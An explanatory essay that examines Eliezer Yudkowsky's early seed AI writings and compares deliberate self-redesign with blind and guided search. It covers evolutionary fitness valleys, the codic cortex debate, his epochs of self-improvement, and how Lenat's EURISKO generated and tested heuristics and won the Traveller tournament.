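# Deliberate self-redesign and blind search: the early seed AI argument and how AI systems actually improve

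## What a seed AI was, and two ways to improve a program

A seed AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that starts well below human ability and improves by redesigning its own program, with each redesign making it better able to carry out the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, developed the idea in online texts between 1998 and 2002. He wrote the later ones for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he had co-founded, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The broader idea of a self-improving machine is older. On his website, Yudkowsky credits the statistician I. J. Good with the phrase "intelligence explosion", meaning the loop in which a sufficiently smart AI rewrites itself, becomes smarter and does it again.

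Yudkowsky also claimed that a seed AI would improve because it understood its own workings and could plan changes to them. He considered trial and error, like that of biological evolution, the poorest form of design. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2002, so we can now examine how they did it.

### The texts and their readers

In *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, Yudkowsky (1998) told a mailing list that his first draft of "Coding a Transhuman AI" was about half finished at 210 kilobytes, and offered "The Art of Seed AIs" as one of several alternative titles. He then wrote a strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which he kept revising into 2000. By "Singularity" he meant the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, and he wrote for people who already knew the word and wanted a Singularity to happen. The target date was 2010, or preferably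 2005, because he feared that nanotechnological war might come first. Volunteers would write an open-source AI architecture, and an industry would grow up around it by selling AI as a tool for programmers. He later added a note calling much of the plan obsolete, since a small private team now looked sufficient.

Version 2.0a of "Coding a Transhuman AI" came out on 18 May 2000. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, announced it with the line "The theory of general intelligence has arrived". Two months later he and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in Atlanta. The institute released "General Intelligence and Seed AI", a short book-length work, on 18 May 2001. That date is slightly uncertain because it comes from *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*,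 followed on 15 June with a nearly book-length work on how to make a seed AI benevolent. He took the underlying AI theory from "General Intelligence and Seed AI" and asked academics and futurists for comments.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, April 2002) is the most developed statement of the theory. It recast the theory as a chapter for a scholarly collection, with evolutionary psychology as its foundation. The collection, *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, was not published until 2007.

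By then Yudkowsky had moved on from this work. He says he considers everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete" and no longer thinks the 2002 theory is useful for building an AI from scratch. He rejects the work as a whole without assessing each claim, so his verdict doesn't settle whether the claim about method is right.

### The definition

Yudkowsky's definition shifted a little over the years. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said that he had invented the term and that a seed AI is one that "understands its own source code" (the program as programmers write it) and can rewrite that code and its architecture. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, ran a notice with nearly the same wording, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*. A later Foresight Institute page, from about early 2001, defines a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding,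 self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", the same wording Yudkowsky used in 2002.

Under the 1999 wording, a program counts as a seed AI only if it can already rewrite itself, while under the 2002 wording it has to be built for that purpose but might be very bad at it for a long time. Yudkowsky expected a young seed AI to start out that way, tinkering with small parts of itself and using simple performance measures supplied by its programmers, who would do nearly all of the real work. He insisted that nobody could skip the hard part by starting with an unintelligent core and letting it bootstrap. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving and 10% into making it friendly. The later definition in LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry on a community website,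 describes a program that rewrites itself "without human intervention", which would rule out the whole early period as he described it.

Yudkowsky was reacting against the standard AI tools of the time. He listed search trees (which look ahead through possible moves, as a chess program does), neural networks, genetic algorithms and other evolutionary computation (which breed designs by mutation and selection), and semantic nets (diagrams of concepts joined by labelled links). He complained that each of these stands alone, so a programmer can build one without any existing machinery, and that the field therefore kept reusing them and hoping that one was the secret of intelligence. He called this search for a single simple principle underneath a complicated thing "physics envy". He wanted a "supersystem" of many specialised parts that depend on one another, planned as a whole by its designers.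 *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) named as an early goal a single "choreographed" thought, with nothing spontaneous about it and every piece of machinery set up in advance.

He made one concession, that neural networks and evolutionary methods can learn to solve any problem in which small changes bring small visible gains, if the computer is fast enough. Today's language models are neural networks, and computers have become much faster, so the concession looks considerably larger now than it did in 2002.

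### Natural selection, and design-and-test

From early on, some readers thought of seed AI as a kind of artificial evolution. Yudkowsky defined the term in a 1999 message disputing a correspondent's claim that the idea was analogous to the evolution of life.

Copying errors and the shuffling of genes produce heritable differences among offspring, and natural selection makes the differences that help their bearers leave more offspring common. Selection favors a variant only if it helps now, in current bodies and surroundings, so a part that is useful only alongside another part cannot spread until the other is already widespread. Yudkowsky gives a toy calculation in which an eye needs five parts, each part has its own gene, and each gene occurs independently in 20% of the population. The chance of being born with a complete eye is then 0.2 to the fifth power, or 1 in 3,125, which gives selection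 very little to act on.

Without the biology, evolution is a simple cycle of proposing a change, measuring the result, and keeping or discarding the change. This is design-and-test, and engineers do it too. Yudkowsky calls evolution "the degenerate case of design-and-test where intelligence equals zero." He means this more or less as an insult to evolution, but it also implies that design-and-test can be done with varying degrees of intelligence.

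### Three ways to speed up a sorting routine

A simple program sorts a list of numbers by comparing each number with its neighbour and swapping any pair that is in the wrong order. It goes through the list about as many times as there are numbers, so sorting 10,000 numbers takes roughly 100 million comparisons. Three improvers try to make the program faster, and all face the same test, which is that the output must be in order and the program must take less time to run.

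A random editor makes arbitrary changes to the program, such as altering a character or deleting a line. Nearly all of its edits crash the program or leave the list out of order, and it discards them. With enough tries, it may find one that helps. Each pass moves the largest remaining number to its final place at the bottom of the list, so each pass could stop one place earlier than the last. A small edit to a single line makes this change and halves the number of comparisons to about 50 million. The editor keeps the edit because the program ran faster, but it has no representation of the fact that the bottom of the list was already in order.

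A programmer who understands the routine asks why it needs so many comparisons, and sees that it keeps comparing numbers whose order already follows from earlier comparisons. She considers splitting the list in half, sorting each half the same way, and merging the two by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Merging takes at most one comparison per number, and a list of 10,000 numbers can be halved about 14 times. So before writing any code, she expects no more than 140,000 comparisons, about 700 times fewer than the original. She still runs the test, mostly to catch mistakes. The random editor would have great trouble finding this method, because the splitting code without the merging code leaves the list in two sorted pieces, which fails the test, and the merging code without the splitting code has nothing useful to merge.

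A guided editor might be a language model that has read thousands of sorting programs, or just a rule such as "look for loops that repeat finished work". It proposes ten rewrites, most of which at least run, and the split-and-merge method is quite likely among them. The procedure then times the rewrites and keeps the fastest. The guided editor may understand why that rewrite is fastest, but the procedure works either way because it checks only the timing.

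These are examples of blind search, deliberate redesign and guided search. Blind search generates changes without regard to whether they will help, and keeps those that test well. Deliberate redesign chooses a change because a model of how the system works predicts it will help. Guided search uses some knowledge of what might help to propose changes, but still selects among them by testing.

"Blind" and "deliberate" are ends of a scale, and hardly anything sits exactly at either end. The programmer will find that the old method beats splitting and merging for very short lists, so she switches to it below some length. To choose that length, she tries 8, 16 and 32 and times them, which is a small search inside a deliberate design. Whoever wrote the random editor used knowledge about programs to decide which lines it may change and how big an edit can be. Even natural evolution is not quite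 at the blind end. Yudkowsky allowed that some genes come to control large features of the body, so that one small mutation can produce a coherent large change. He thought this improved the picture "somewhat" but was still no substitute for intelligence.

### Some terms from present-day machine learning

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which hold what the network has learned. Nobody writes them by hand. Training sets them from examples, usually by gradient descent, in which a computer works out which small change to all the weights together would most reduce the network's error, makes that change, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

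Hyperparameters are the settings that people (or other programs) choose before training begins, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it is the core of today's chat assistants and coding agents. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that holds its prompts, gives it tools such as a web browser or a code runner, and sets the order of operations.

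In these terms, the 1999 definition is hard to apply to a language model. A seed AI was supposed to read and rewrite its source code. The source code that runs a language model is fairly short, and reading all of it would teach the model almost nothing about how it, in particular, answers a question, because that information is in the weights.

### Five questions

Since most real cases fall somewhere in the middle of the scale, the labels alone settle little. Five questions get further.

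1. What does the improver change? It could be the weights, the hyperparameters, the training program, the scaffold, or some rule of thumb that the system uses. Yudkowsky, in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, drew a similar line between consciously modifying cognitive content and consciously modifying source code.

2. Where do candidate changes come from? The random editor gets them from dice, the guided editor from other people's programs, and the programmer from her account of why the routine is slow.

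3. On what grounds does the improver accept a change? A measurement is the common answer, though a mathematical proof or a person's judgement would also do. Measurements cover only the cases that somebody measured. A sorting routine that passes on lists without duplicates may fail on the first list that has one.

4. Does the improver know why the change works? Yudkowsky put the optimizing compiler at the bottom here. This is a tool that translates a program into faster machine instructions while leaving its method alone, so it would make each of the 100 million comparisons quicker and would still make all of them. One rung up, in his ordering, is a system that can tell what two differently built versions of the same component have in common, because it grasps what the component is for.

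5. Does the gain make the improver better at improving? Yudkowsky called a process weakly self-improving when a roughly constant improver works on a growing store of content. Human culture was his example, since knowledge piled up for millennia while brains stayed about the same. In a strongly self-improving process the gains also raise the intelligence of the improver, and he warned that nobody could infer the speed of such a process from the growth of culture.

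The last question needs a careful answer, because a gain can in a sense feed back into the improver without making it any better at choosing edits. If the random editor uses the sorting routine to rank its own candidates by speed, a faster routine lets it try slightly more edits in an hour, but those edits are as random as before.

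## The argument for deliberate redesign in the texts of 2000 to 2002

The fullest version of the argument is in the third and last part of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, where Yudkowsky assumes that a feeble general intelligence already exists and asks how it should get better. He argues, roughly, that natural selection tests changes without understanding them, so it is very poor at finding changes that help only in combination. The parts of a mind depend on one another, so many of the best improvements are combinations of that kind. A designer who understands the parts can make several changes at once. An AI with even a little understanding of itself could do some of this designing, so he thinks it would be odd to build such an AI and then improve it by random edits.

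### A designer with no intelligence

Yudkowsky calls evolution design-and-test with zero intelligence because it has several handicaps. Mutations are atomic, meaning that each makes one small, unplanned change. Recombination shuffles the parents' genes at random. Changes happen at the lowest level, in the letters of the DNA, so nothing in the process corresponds to an instruction like "make the arm longer". Selection tests whole organisms, so a gene for an excellent liver can disappear because its first bearer had a bad heart. The measure of success is also purely inductive. A design spreads because it worked for past organisms, without any reasoning about future conditions.

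A year earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky illustrated the point about whole organisms by saying that evolution can't try ten livers in one body and keep the best, so it has to try ten people. He acknowledges in a footnote that the immune system does breed and select cells inside a single body.

An engineer can remove these handicaps one at a time. The random editor that worked on the sorting routine makes changes as blindly as mutation does, but it tests one routine by itself, on lists that somebody chose. So a process can propose changes blindly and still have a well-designed test. In an endnote to the passage, Yudkowsky says that viewing evolution through his theory of deliberate thought gives only a "loose analogy", a much weaker claim than the passage's own phrase, "degenerate case". But the argument depends only on the handicaps, which are real.

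He also thought that selection pressure was limited. Only so many organisms die or fail to breed in a generation, and all the varying genes share the resulting pressure, so selection has refined old adaptations far more than recent ones. Deliberate thought evolved last, and by his count modern humans have existed for only 50,000 to 100,000 years, so the older parts of the brain have had hardly any time to adapt to it. He therefore expected the human mind to have a huge number of small optimizations, but also gaps in its higher-level organization that a designer could fill.

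### Changes that help only together

Yudkowsky writes, "Evolution never refactors its code." Refactoring a program means reorganising its structure without changing its behaviour, usually to make later changes easier. It tends to involve many edits at once, and the program doesn't work when only half of them are in place. He says evolution will stumble on a thousand separate optimizations far more easily than on a simultaneous dependency, in which two changes help together but do harm separately.

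His example is the genetic code. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, called codons, and each codon specifies an amino acid to add to a protein or marks the protein's end. There are 64 codons but only 20 standard amino acids, so most amino acids have several codons. Assigning a redundant codon to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins, but evolution hasn't done this because genes all over the genome already use that codon in its old sense. Changing its meaning would damage the proteins made from all those genes at once, unless millions of other changes simultaneously replaced each old use with an equivalent codon.

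Blind search becomes much slower when an improvement requires several edits at once. Suppose a program has 1,000 possible edits, two of which improve it together but harm it separately. A procedure that tests edits one at a time will reject both. Testing every pair requires 499,500 tests, which take about six days at one test per second. If the improvement needs three edits, there are 166,167,000 triples, and testing them all takes more than five years. Sets of four would take 1,300 years. A designer who knows which edits belong together needs one attempt in every case.

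The comparison favors the designer by assuming she already has the knowledge she needs. But a rough sense of where to look, plus blind testing of what remains, would give her most of the advantage of full understanding. If she could only narrow the 1,000 edits to 50 plausible ones, she could test all 1,225 pairs in about twenty minutes, or all 19,600 triples in about five and a half hours. And if either edit of the pair brings even a slight gain alone, blind search no longer has to find both at once. It can find that edit in at most 1,000 tests and its partner in at most 999 more.

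### Can evolution cross the gap?

Yudkowsky says that humans routinely plan coordinated changes, but that evolution can produce them only when they can arrive one at a time or when a single genetic change has several effects.

Evolution can produce an improvement that requires two mutations even when either one alone is harmful. Biologists call this situation a fitness valley, and they can estimate how long a population takes to cross it using the standard mathematics of population genetics. Selection removes copies of a harmful mutation, but new ones keep appearing, so its frequency settles at about the mutation rate divided by the disadvantage it causes. This leaves a small number of carriers, and one of their descendants may acquire the second mutation before selection removes the line.

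A hypothetical population of a trillion bacteria reproduces without exchanging genes. Each of two mutations arises once in a billion births. Either mutation alone reduces its carriers' offspring by 1%, while having both increases them by 5%. About one in ten million bacteria then carries each mutation, so some 200,000 carry one or the other. About once in 5,000 generations, a carrier's offspring gains the other mutation. Roughly nine in ten of these double mutants' lineages die out by chance while they are still rare, so the population waits about 50,000 generations for one that survives, or 14 years at ten generations a day.

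The same calculation for a population of 10,000 gives a wait of five trillion generations, so "impossible" is nearly accurate for large animals. (Sexual reproduction complicates the calculation because it can both bring the two mutations together and separate them.) Requiring a third mutation, with every incomplete set carrying the same 1% disadvantage, raises the wait for the trillion bacteria to about 170 billion generations. Some valleys are easier to cross, because chance alone can spread the intermediate step if it does almost no harm or the population is small. But when each incomplete step does noticeable harm, blind variation needs an enormous number of tries to produce two required mutations, and each additional one multiplies the wait by millions.

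The genetic code shows the same pattern. It has changed in a few places. Human mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy from food, have a small genome of their own, in which a codon that normally means "stop" specifies the amino acid tryptophan. Some single-celled archaea use another stop codon to add a 22nd amino acid, pyrrolysine, which is the kind of extension Yudkowsky asked about. He had limited his claim to complex organisms, and these cases fit his reasoning well. The human mitochondrial genome codes for only 13 proteins, so changing a codon's meaning there affects far fewer proteins. The obstacle to evolution is the number of things that would have to change together, which varies a lot from one system to another.

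### Why use unintelligent steps at all?

Yudkowsky then ranks the automatic tools available to AI projects. An optimizing compiler is a tiny step. Directed evolution, which breeds a piece of software toward a measurable goal, is a larger step when the piece is modular and the goal is clear, but each individual change is still unintelligent. He asks why a project that is by assumption building an AI should settle for unintelligent changes.

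In 2001 Yudkowsky argued against people who thought blind mutation was more creative than thought. He conceded that programs evolved through millions or billions of mutations sometimes beat the best work of human programmers. He considered the comparison unfair, because no human has the patience to make a billion attempts. A fast AI might be able to make that many, and it would then have to decide how much thought to put into each one.

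He gives the AI a budget of 1,000 units of computing, with 10 units needed to test a proposed change. The AI could spend 990 units thinking and test one change, or think less and test more changes. The first three columns below come from his example. The last column adds a calculation of how often a single try must succeed for the whole budget to have a 65% chance of at least one success, assuming the tries are independent.

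| Number of tries | Thought per try | Cost of each test | Success rate needed per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 10 | 65% |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 1.0% |

Whether thinking beats blind search depends on the problem. If one in fifty values for a number in a program would be an improvement, a hundred blind tries will very probably find one, and there's little reason to think hard. But if the task is to find the one good pair among 1,000 edits, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and a hundred blind tries have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding it.

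Yudkowsky left the general question open, but he judged that cases favouring naturalistic evolution were very rare, for the good reason that larger components take more computation to test. If thinking through a change takes 90 units of computation and testing it takes 10, an AI that skips the thinking can test ten changes with the computation it would otherwise use on one. If the test takes 10,000 units, skipping the thinking saves less than 1%, so the AI might as well think first. He thought blind or nearly blind changes became practical only for components smaller than about a single function, such as a sorting routine, and even there he would try simple heuristics alongside them.

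Yudkowsky did allow evolution a place at the start. "Directed evolution is a tool of infant AIs," he wrote, meaning systems whose thinking is too weak to be worth much. *Levels of Organization* describes the same difficulty as a chicken-and-egg limit. An AI can't use its intelligence to help build itself until it has some, and until the whole system runs, it has only the limited intelligence of its separate parts. Yudkowsky pointed out that a young AI would have trouble understanding itself for the same reason it would have trouble understanding anything complicated. He still expected it to be useful for small, dull jobs, because it wouldn't get bored with them as people do.

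This concession weakens his argument more than he seems to notice. A young AI works on small parts with simple performance measures, which are also the conditions in which blind search does best. So throughout the early period, deliberate redesign has to compete with blind search under those conditions, while the AI's understanding is at its weakest.

### Physics envy and the interdependent mind

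The argument also depends on the premise that a mind is not one simple mechanism that improves with every small adjustment. If it were, simultaneous dependencies would hardly matter, and blind search would work fine. Yudkowsky argues for this premise in the opening part of the chapter by criticizing physics envy.

He argues that simplicity is the right goal for physics because physicists are looking for an unknown bottom layer. The bottom layer of an AI is already known to be ones and zeroes, and the work lies in arranging them. Similarly, someone who knows that bicycles are made of atoms still doesn't know which atoms to use or where to put them. He compares a mind to a body, which stops working when the heart is removed rather than becoming slightly less efficient. He blames physics envy for a research culture in which researchers tried one idea per project and discarded it in the next.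 Even the design of EURISKO, the self-modifying program he most admired, was almost never reused.

Yudkowsky also criticized programmers who copy the surface of thought and leave out the layers that produce it. He compared them to a research team that doesn't know how a computer adds. A chip adds two 32-bit numbers by applying simple rules to their binary digits. The team instead tries to list every fact of addition, such as two plus two equals four, and needs a table with eighteen billion billion entries. The team might then conclude that addition requires vast stores of common sense. Yudkowsky thought much of AI had made this mistake about concepts, though he admitted that the analogy was partly unfair and proved nothing about the actual field.

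Nearly all the evidence that minds, like hearts and bodies, are made of interdependent parts comes from the human brain, which evolved. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument, because on his own account evolution takes only steps that are useful immediately or almost immediately. If evolution produced a mind full of interdependent parts, then it followed a path on which practically every step was useful by itself. The parts may not have depended on one another when they first appeared. Yudkowsky believed there were many other good designs that no such path reaches, and there could be, but evolution did reach the one clear example of general intelligence.

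Late in Part III, Yudkowsky says that a general intelligence might not be needed to set off self-improvement, and adds, "Evolution managed without it." In 2001 he had listed several assumptions as prudent for safety planning, including that self-modifying systems without general intelligence could begin an open-ended growth in complexity. In the same work he guessed that a crude evolutionary contest, scored on chess, might produce a superintelligence if run on a machine doing about 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second.

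Yudkowsky also conceded that neural networks and evolutionary methods can achieve more with more computing power, since the slope they climb has to be shallow only "relative to available computing power". Methods that cannot get past a dependency in a thousand tests may do so in a trillion, as the bacteria do, and he expected computing power per dollar to go on doubling every eighteen months. He called such methods "generically" intelligent, as opposed to generally intelligent, and denied that they could replace a complete system. Whether they could reach general intelligence depends on how steep the slopes leading to it are, which the chapter does not estimate.

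In another endnote he granted that a project might discover the right architecture without planning it. A commercial AI with many kinds of customers could start as a loose collection of special-purpose functions. Its developers could later find that the internal machinery their research kept producing suggested a deeper, more integrated design.

### A sense for code

Yudkowsky thought that people, the only deliberate programmers available for comparison, were poor at programming. Nothing in human evolution prepared the brain for writing software. He compared a programmer to a blind painter without a visual cortex who has to place one pixel at a time, and wrote that programs are fragile as a result. He proposed giving a seed AI a codic modality, a sense that would take in program code as the visual cortex takes in light. It would cover everything from a simple teaching language to the machine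 code of the AI's own hardware. He thought an AI with this sense might program better than people well before it matched their general intelligence.

Two days after Yudkowsky announced "Coding a Transhuman AI" 2.0a, Hal Finney wrote to the mailing list that he had never understood the idea of a codic cortex. It reminded him of the "watchmakers" in a series of science-fiction novels, animals that manipulate machinery by instinct, without intelligence. Billy Brown, another reader, replied that an AI without a codic cortex would have to program as people do, thinking consciously about every step and seeing only indirectly what the machine was doing.

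Yudkowsky (2000) gave the clearest explanation on 24 May, in *What is a codic cortex?*. When a person reads a program that plays tic-tac-toe, she works out what each line should do and builds up an argument that the whole program plays the game. Unless the program is very short, she loses track and reasons about what she believes the code does instead of the code itself. An AI with a codic modality would perceive all the code and its larger features together, up to the limits of its working memory. A line that followed a pointer (a stored memory address) without checking that the address was valid would stand out to the AI as an edge does in a picture. Yudkowsky wrote: "A codic cortex doesn't write code. It sees code." The rest of the mind would then supply the purposes and designs.

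He illustrated the division of labour with chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov, has no chess sense as he used the term, because it examines positions one by one without detecting patterns that recur among them. Kasparov has no chess sense either, but he has formed very powerful concepts about chess on top of an ordinary visual cortex.

Yudkowsky also suggested building part of the sense by running each line of code on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, to get a statistical picture of what the line does. The understanding that was supposed to replace blind testing would therefore begin with a great many test runs, although their results would inform a model rather than select the best candidate.

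J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who wrote about nanotechnology and AI, made the most serious objection in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*. He argued that people were already getting exponentially better at programming. A few lines of code could do what had once taken a whole box of punched cards, because people had invented better languages, tools and algorithms. They did this by learning new ideas, without rearranging their neurons, and Hall had seen no argument that working at the level of ideas is less effective.

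He also thinks Yudkowsky was wrong about which part of programming is hard. Much of the low-level work is bookkeeping, which simple programs do faster than people. The difficult part is inventing concepts and representations, and understanding whatever the program is about. That takes the whole mind, so a specialised organ is not very likely to program much better than the mind does everything else. He points to automatic programming, a branch of AI that tried to turn ordinary specifications into working code. According to one of his mentors, who did his doctorate on the field's last project, it failed because nobody could build the part that understood the specifications without first solving general AI. He adds that an AI of average human ability would, like the average person, know "nothing" about how AIs work.

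The texts allow a reply to Hall. Yudkowsky claimed that concepts form out of what a mind perceives, so a mind that perceives more of a program has more to form concepts from. He never claimed that the codic modality would supply the concepts itself. Kasparov's ideas about chess are the hard part of his skill, but they still depend on being able to see the board. On this view, the bookkeeping and the ideas are less separate than Hall suggests, because a programmer who can't keep track of a large program is unlikely to notice the pattern that would simplify it. Yudkowsky agreed that improvement through ideas happens and is exponential, but he used it as his example of weak self-improvement.

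The reply answers only part of Hall's objection, and Hall has the stronger argument on the rest. An AI wouldn't learn anything about weather from a better view of a weather simulation's code. Similarly, improving an AI's code requires understanding what thinking is, which a sense for code doesn't provide. Yudkowsky would presumably have agreed, since he thought general intelligence contributed most, but that would make the codic modality a useful aid and not the reason an AI would program better than its makers. It is plausible that perception helps with concepts, but Yudkowsky had built nothing to test this.

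### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky classes both human culture and the evolution of the human line as weak self-improvement, in which content accumulates but the improver stays much the same. The later stages of human evolution came faster because each new ability created uses for the next and increased the pressure to acquire it, but natural selection itself did not improve.

A strongly self-improving process would have no precedent. When an AI improves one of its own components, it becomes partly the cause of that component, which Yudkowsky calls self-encapsulation. If its programmers later make the AI more intelligent in some other way, it can improve the component again without further work from them. These secondary gains stay small if the AI has rewritten only a few small parts, but if it has rewritten many, one improvement may set off a long series.

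Yudkowsky compared this to a row of dominoes. The size of one domino matters less than the spacing between them, which represents whether each improvement triggers at least one more of similar size. If each improvement triggers on average half of another, one initial improvement leads to a total of two. If it triggers nine-tenths of another, the total is ten. If it triggers one or more, the series on average doesn't stop. Yudkowsky said he had no idea where real systems would cross that line, or how fast progress would be afterwards. It might be slower than exponential at first, because the intelligence making the improvements would be so weak.

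He expected a seed AI to pass through several epochs on the way, and he listed them on separate scales. The table shows three of these scales side by side, but an AI could be further along on one than on another.

| Epoch | What the AI understands about code | Where its improvements come from | Who drives development |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | It can transform code without changing the method | A few fixed routines, soon exhausted | Programmers; the AI adds no more than an ordinary compiler |
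| Second | It can exchange one method for another that serves the same simple purpose | Search, with exponentially more computing for each steady gain | Programmers; the AI improves a handful of components |
| Third | It can connect a simple measure of usefulness to a particular algorithm, and so could invent algorithms | A steady supply of mostly minor ideas; only the programmers' work opens up new kinds | Programmers supply nearly all the creativity; the AI may do much of the labour |
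| Fourth | It can follow a line from the idea of intelligence down to its own source code | Its own gains sometimes open up new kinds of improvement | Both make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time |

The first column measures what Yudkowsky called holonic understanding. The writer Arthur Koestler used "holonic" to describe something that is both a whole made of parts and a part of a larger whole. An AI with this kind of understanding could look at a piece of its memory system and see what that piece consists of and what it does for thinking.

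The third and fourth epochs differ more than they seem to, because in the third the AI might do most of the programming while progress still came almost entirely from people. The share of the work an AI does is therefore a poor guide to how far self-improvement has advanced. In the fourth epoch, the programmers are still ahead of the AI. Yudkowsky ended the list there, remarking that the obvious next stages, in which the AI equals and then overtakes its programmers, were more or less taboo in the field.

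### What he predicted and what he recommended

Much of this argument was advice. Yudkowsky described *The Plan to Singularity* as an "interventionist timeline", a description of how to change the future rather than a forecast. The plan also called for selling a codic cortex, starting with an intelligent debugger for human programmers. *Levels of Organization* recommends that designers plan the whole system together, give it a sense for code, aim for general intelligence first, and let the system use whatever intelligence it has to help improve itself.

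Yudkowsky also recommended against directed evolution, and efficiency was only one of his reasons. He worried that selecting AIs on a chess score would strip out every faculty that chess doesn't use, including any benevolence their makers had put in. If blind search produced a very capable AI, that would weaken his argument about efficiency but wouldn't resolve this worry.

Yudkowsky hedged most of his predictions. He thought a successful project was "more likely" to start with a primitive general intelligence and develop it than to follow evolution's route, in which complex but narrow abilities came first. He found it hard to imagine a mature AI using directed evolution for anything much bigger than a sorting routine.

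He made one prediction without hedging it, which was that an alleged AI without significant intelligence to begin with would stay "permanently stuck in the first epoch", as nothing more than an optimizing compiler. This is hard to reconcile with his admission a few pages later that evolution produced general intelligence from an unintelligent start. It is also the easiest of his claims to test, because a single program that began with no understanding of code and then invented useful algorithms would refute it.

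## EURISKO, the program cited as the nearest precedent

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called EURISKO "the best existing example of a seed AI", though the program was already almost twenty years old. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had built it to discover new rules of thumb, including rules for discovering rules. Yudkowsky was impressed that it had done things no human had done, in fields as different as war games and chip design.

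EURISKO could modify its own rules and some of its own code, but its improvements came mostly from guided search. It used rules of thumb to generate changes, much as some recent systems use language models, and used trials to choose which changes to keep. It is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that a program can improve by redesigning itself.

### AM and its limits

EURISKO grew out of AM, a program Lenat wrote for his doctorate to explore elementary mathematics. He gave it about a hundred concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, which are informal rules about what is worth trying. One heuristic was to take any function of two inputs and study what happens when both inputs are the same. This turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) reported that AM defined two hundred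 new concepts in an hour-long run. About half were reasonable mathematics, including the prime numbers and the conjecture that every number breaks down into primes in only one way.

The further AM got from set theory, the less its heuristics helped, and it wasted time on ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even. It needed new heuristics for its new fields but could not produce them. To solve this, Lenat treated heuristics as one more field to explore. He conceived EURISKO in 1976, and his 1983 journal article *EURISKO* is the main account of how it turned out.

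### Concepts, tasks and worth

EURISKO keeps each concept in a frame, a record with labelled slots. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, a journalist's account, describes the frame for an energy gun in a war game. It has slots for the kinds of weapon the gun belongs to, the gun's range and who created the frame. Two other slots hold ratings from 0 to 1,000, both starting at 500. The first rates how useful the gun is on a ship, and it fell to 100 because ships with energy guns kept losing simulated battles. The second rates how useful the frame has been to EURISKO's own work, and it fell to 400 after attempts to find analogies with other weapons produced little.

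Heuristics also have frames, with slots for conditions, actions, a rating and a record of how often the heuristic succeeded and how long it took. Since a heuristic has the same format as everything else, a heuristic that edits frames can edit other heuristics, or itself. One heuristic was to look for more specialised versions of anything that is sometimes useful but sometimes just takes up a lot of time. The heuristic itself fit that description, so EURISKO looked for more specialised versions of it. One of the useful results was a rule to look for extreme specialisations of things that usually waste time.

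EURISKO picks a topic, such as games, and takes the highest-rated task on that topic's agenda. Each task's priority depends on the reasons attached to it. The program checks whether the top task's reasons still hold, gathers the heuristics that might help, and runs them. These heuristics can fill in slots, create frames or add tasks to the agenda. Afterwards the program records the time and the result, and may put an unfinished task back on the agenda with new reasons.

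### One heuristic, from proposal to deletion

Lenat describes how EURISKO generalised one of its own heuristics, H12. H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic was to try generalising any operation with such a record, so EURISKO added that task to its agenda. H12's first condition joined several tests with AND, so all of them had to pass. When the task came up, a third heuristic replaced AND with OR, so that passing one test was enough, and this produced a new heuristic, H12'.

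EURISKO then tried out H12'. It passed its quick first test much more often than H12 had, but it passed the second, stricter test no more often, and the first test ran no faster. EURISKO deleted H12' and wrote several heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another prohibited generalising that first condition at all, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were bound to be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. The first and a variant of the second became permanent.

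This is better than blind search, since a failed edit changed which edits the program tried later. But EURISKO had no explanation of why OR was wrong for H12. It generated several possible lessons and selected among them by their track records, so even its knowledge of how to edit heuristics came from proposing and testing.

### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO's best-known result came from Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules took up about 200 pages, but the battles were tactically simple, so fleet design mostly decided who won. Each ship had about 50 design parameters with roughly ten values each, giving about 10<sup>50</sup> possible ships. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and supplied a reasonable starting fleet of twenty large ships. The game's designers had run their own mathematical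 model, and it also favoured about twenty very large ships.

EURISKO changed fleets at random at first and simulated battles between them. It compared each winning fleet with the loser, proposed rules that would explain the difference, and checked the rules against old battles or new ones. It used the surviving rules to limit later changes. The most general was that the best value for almost any parameter is nearly, but not quite, extreme. The work took 1,300 hours of computing. Since a battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, the program can't have simulated more than 39,000 of them, a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

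The finished fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle against twenty giant ships, EURISKO had 81 ships left to its opponent's 15 after the first exchange of fire, and 46 to one by the fourth. The fleet won the national tournament in July 1981, although nobody on the project had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fast, unarmoured fleet.

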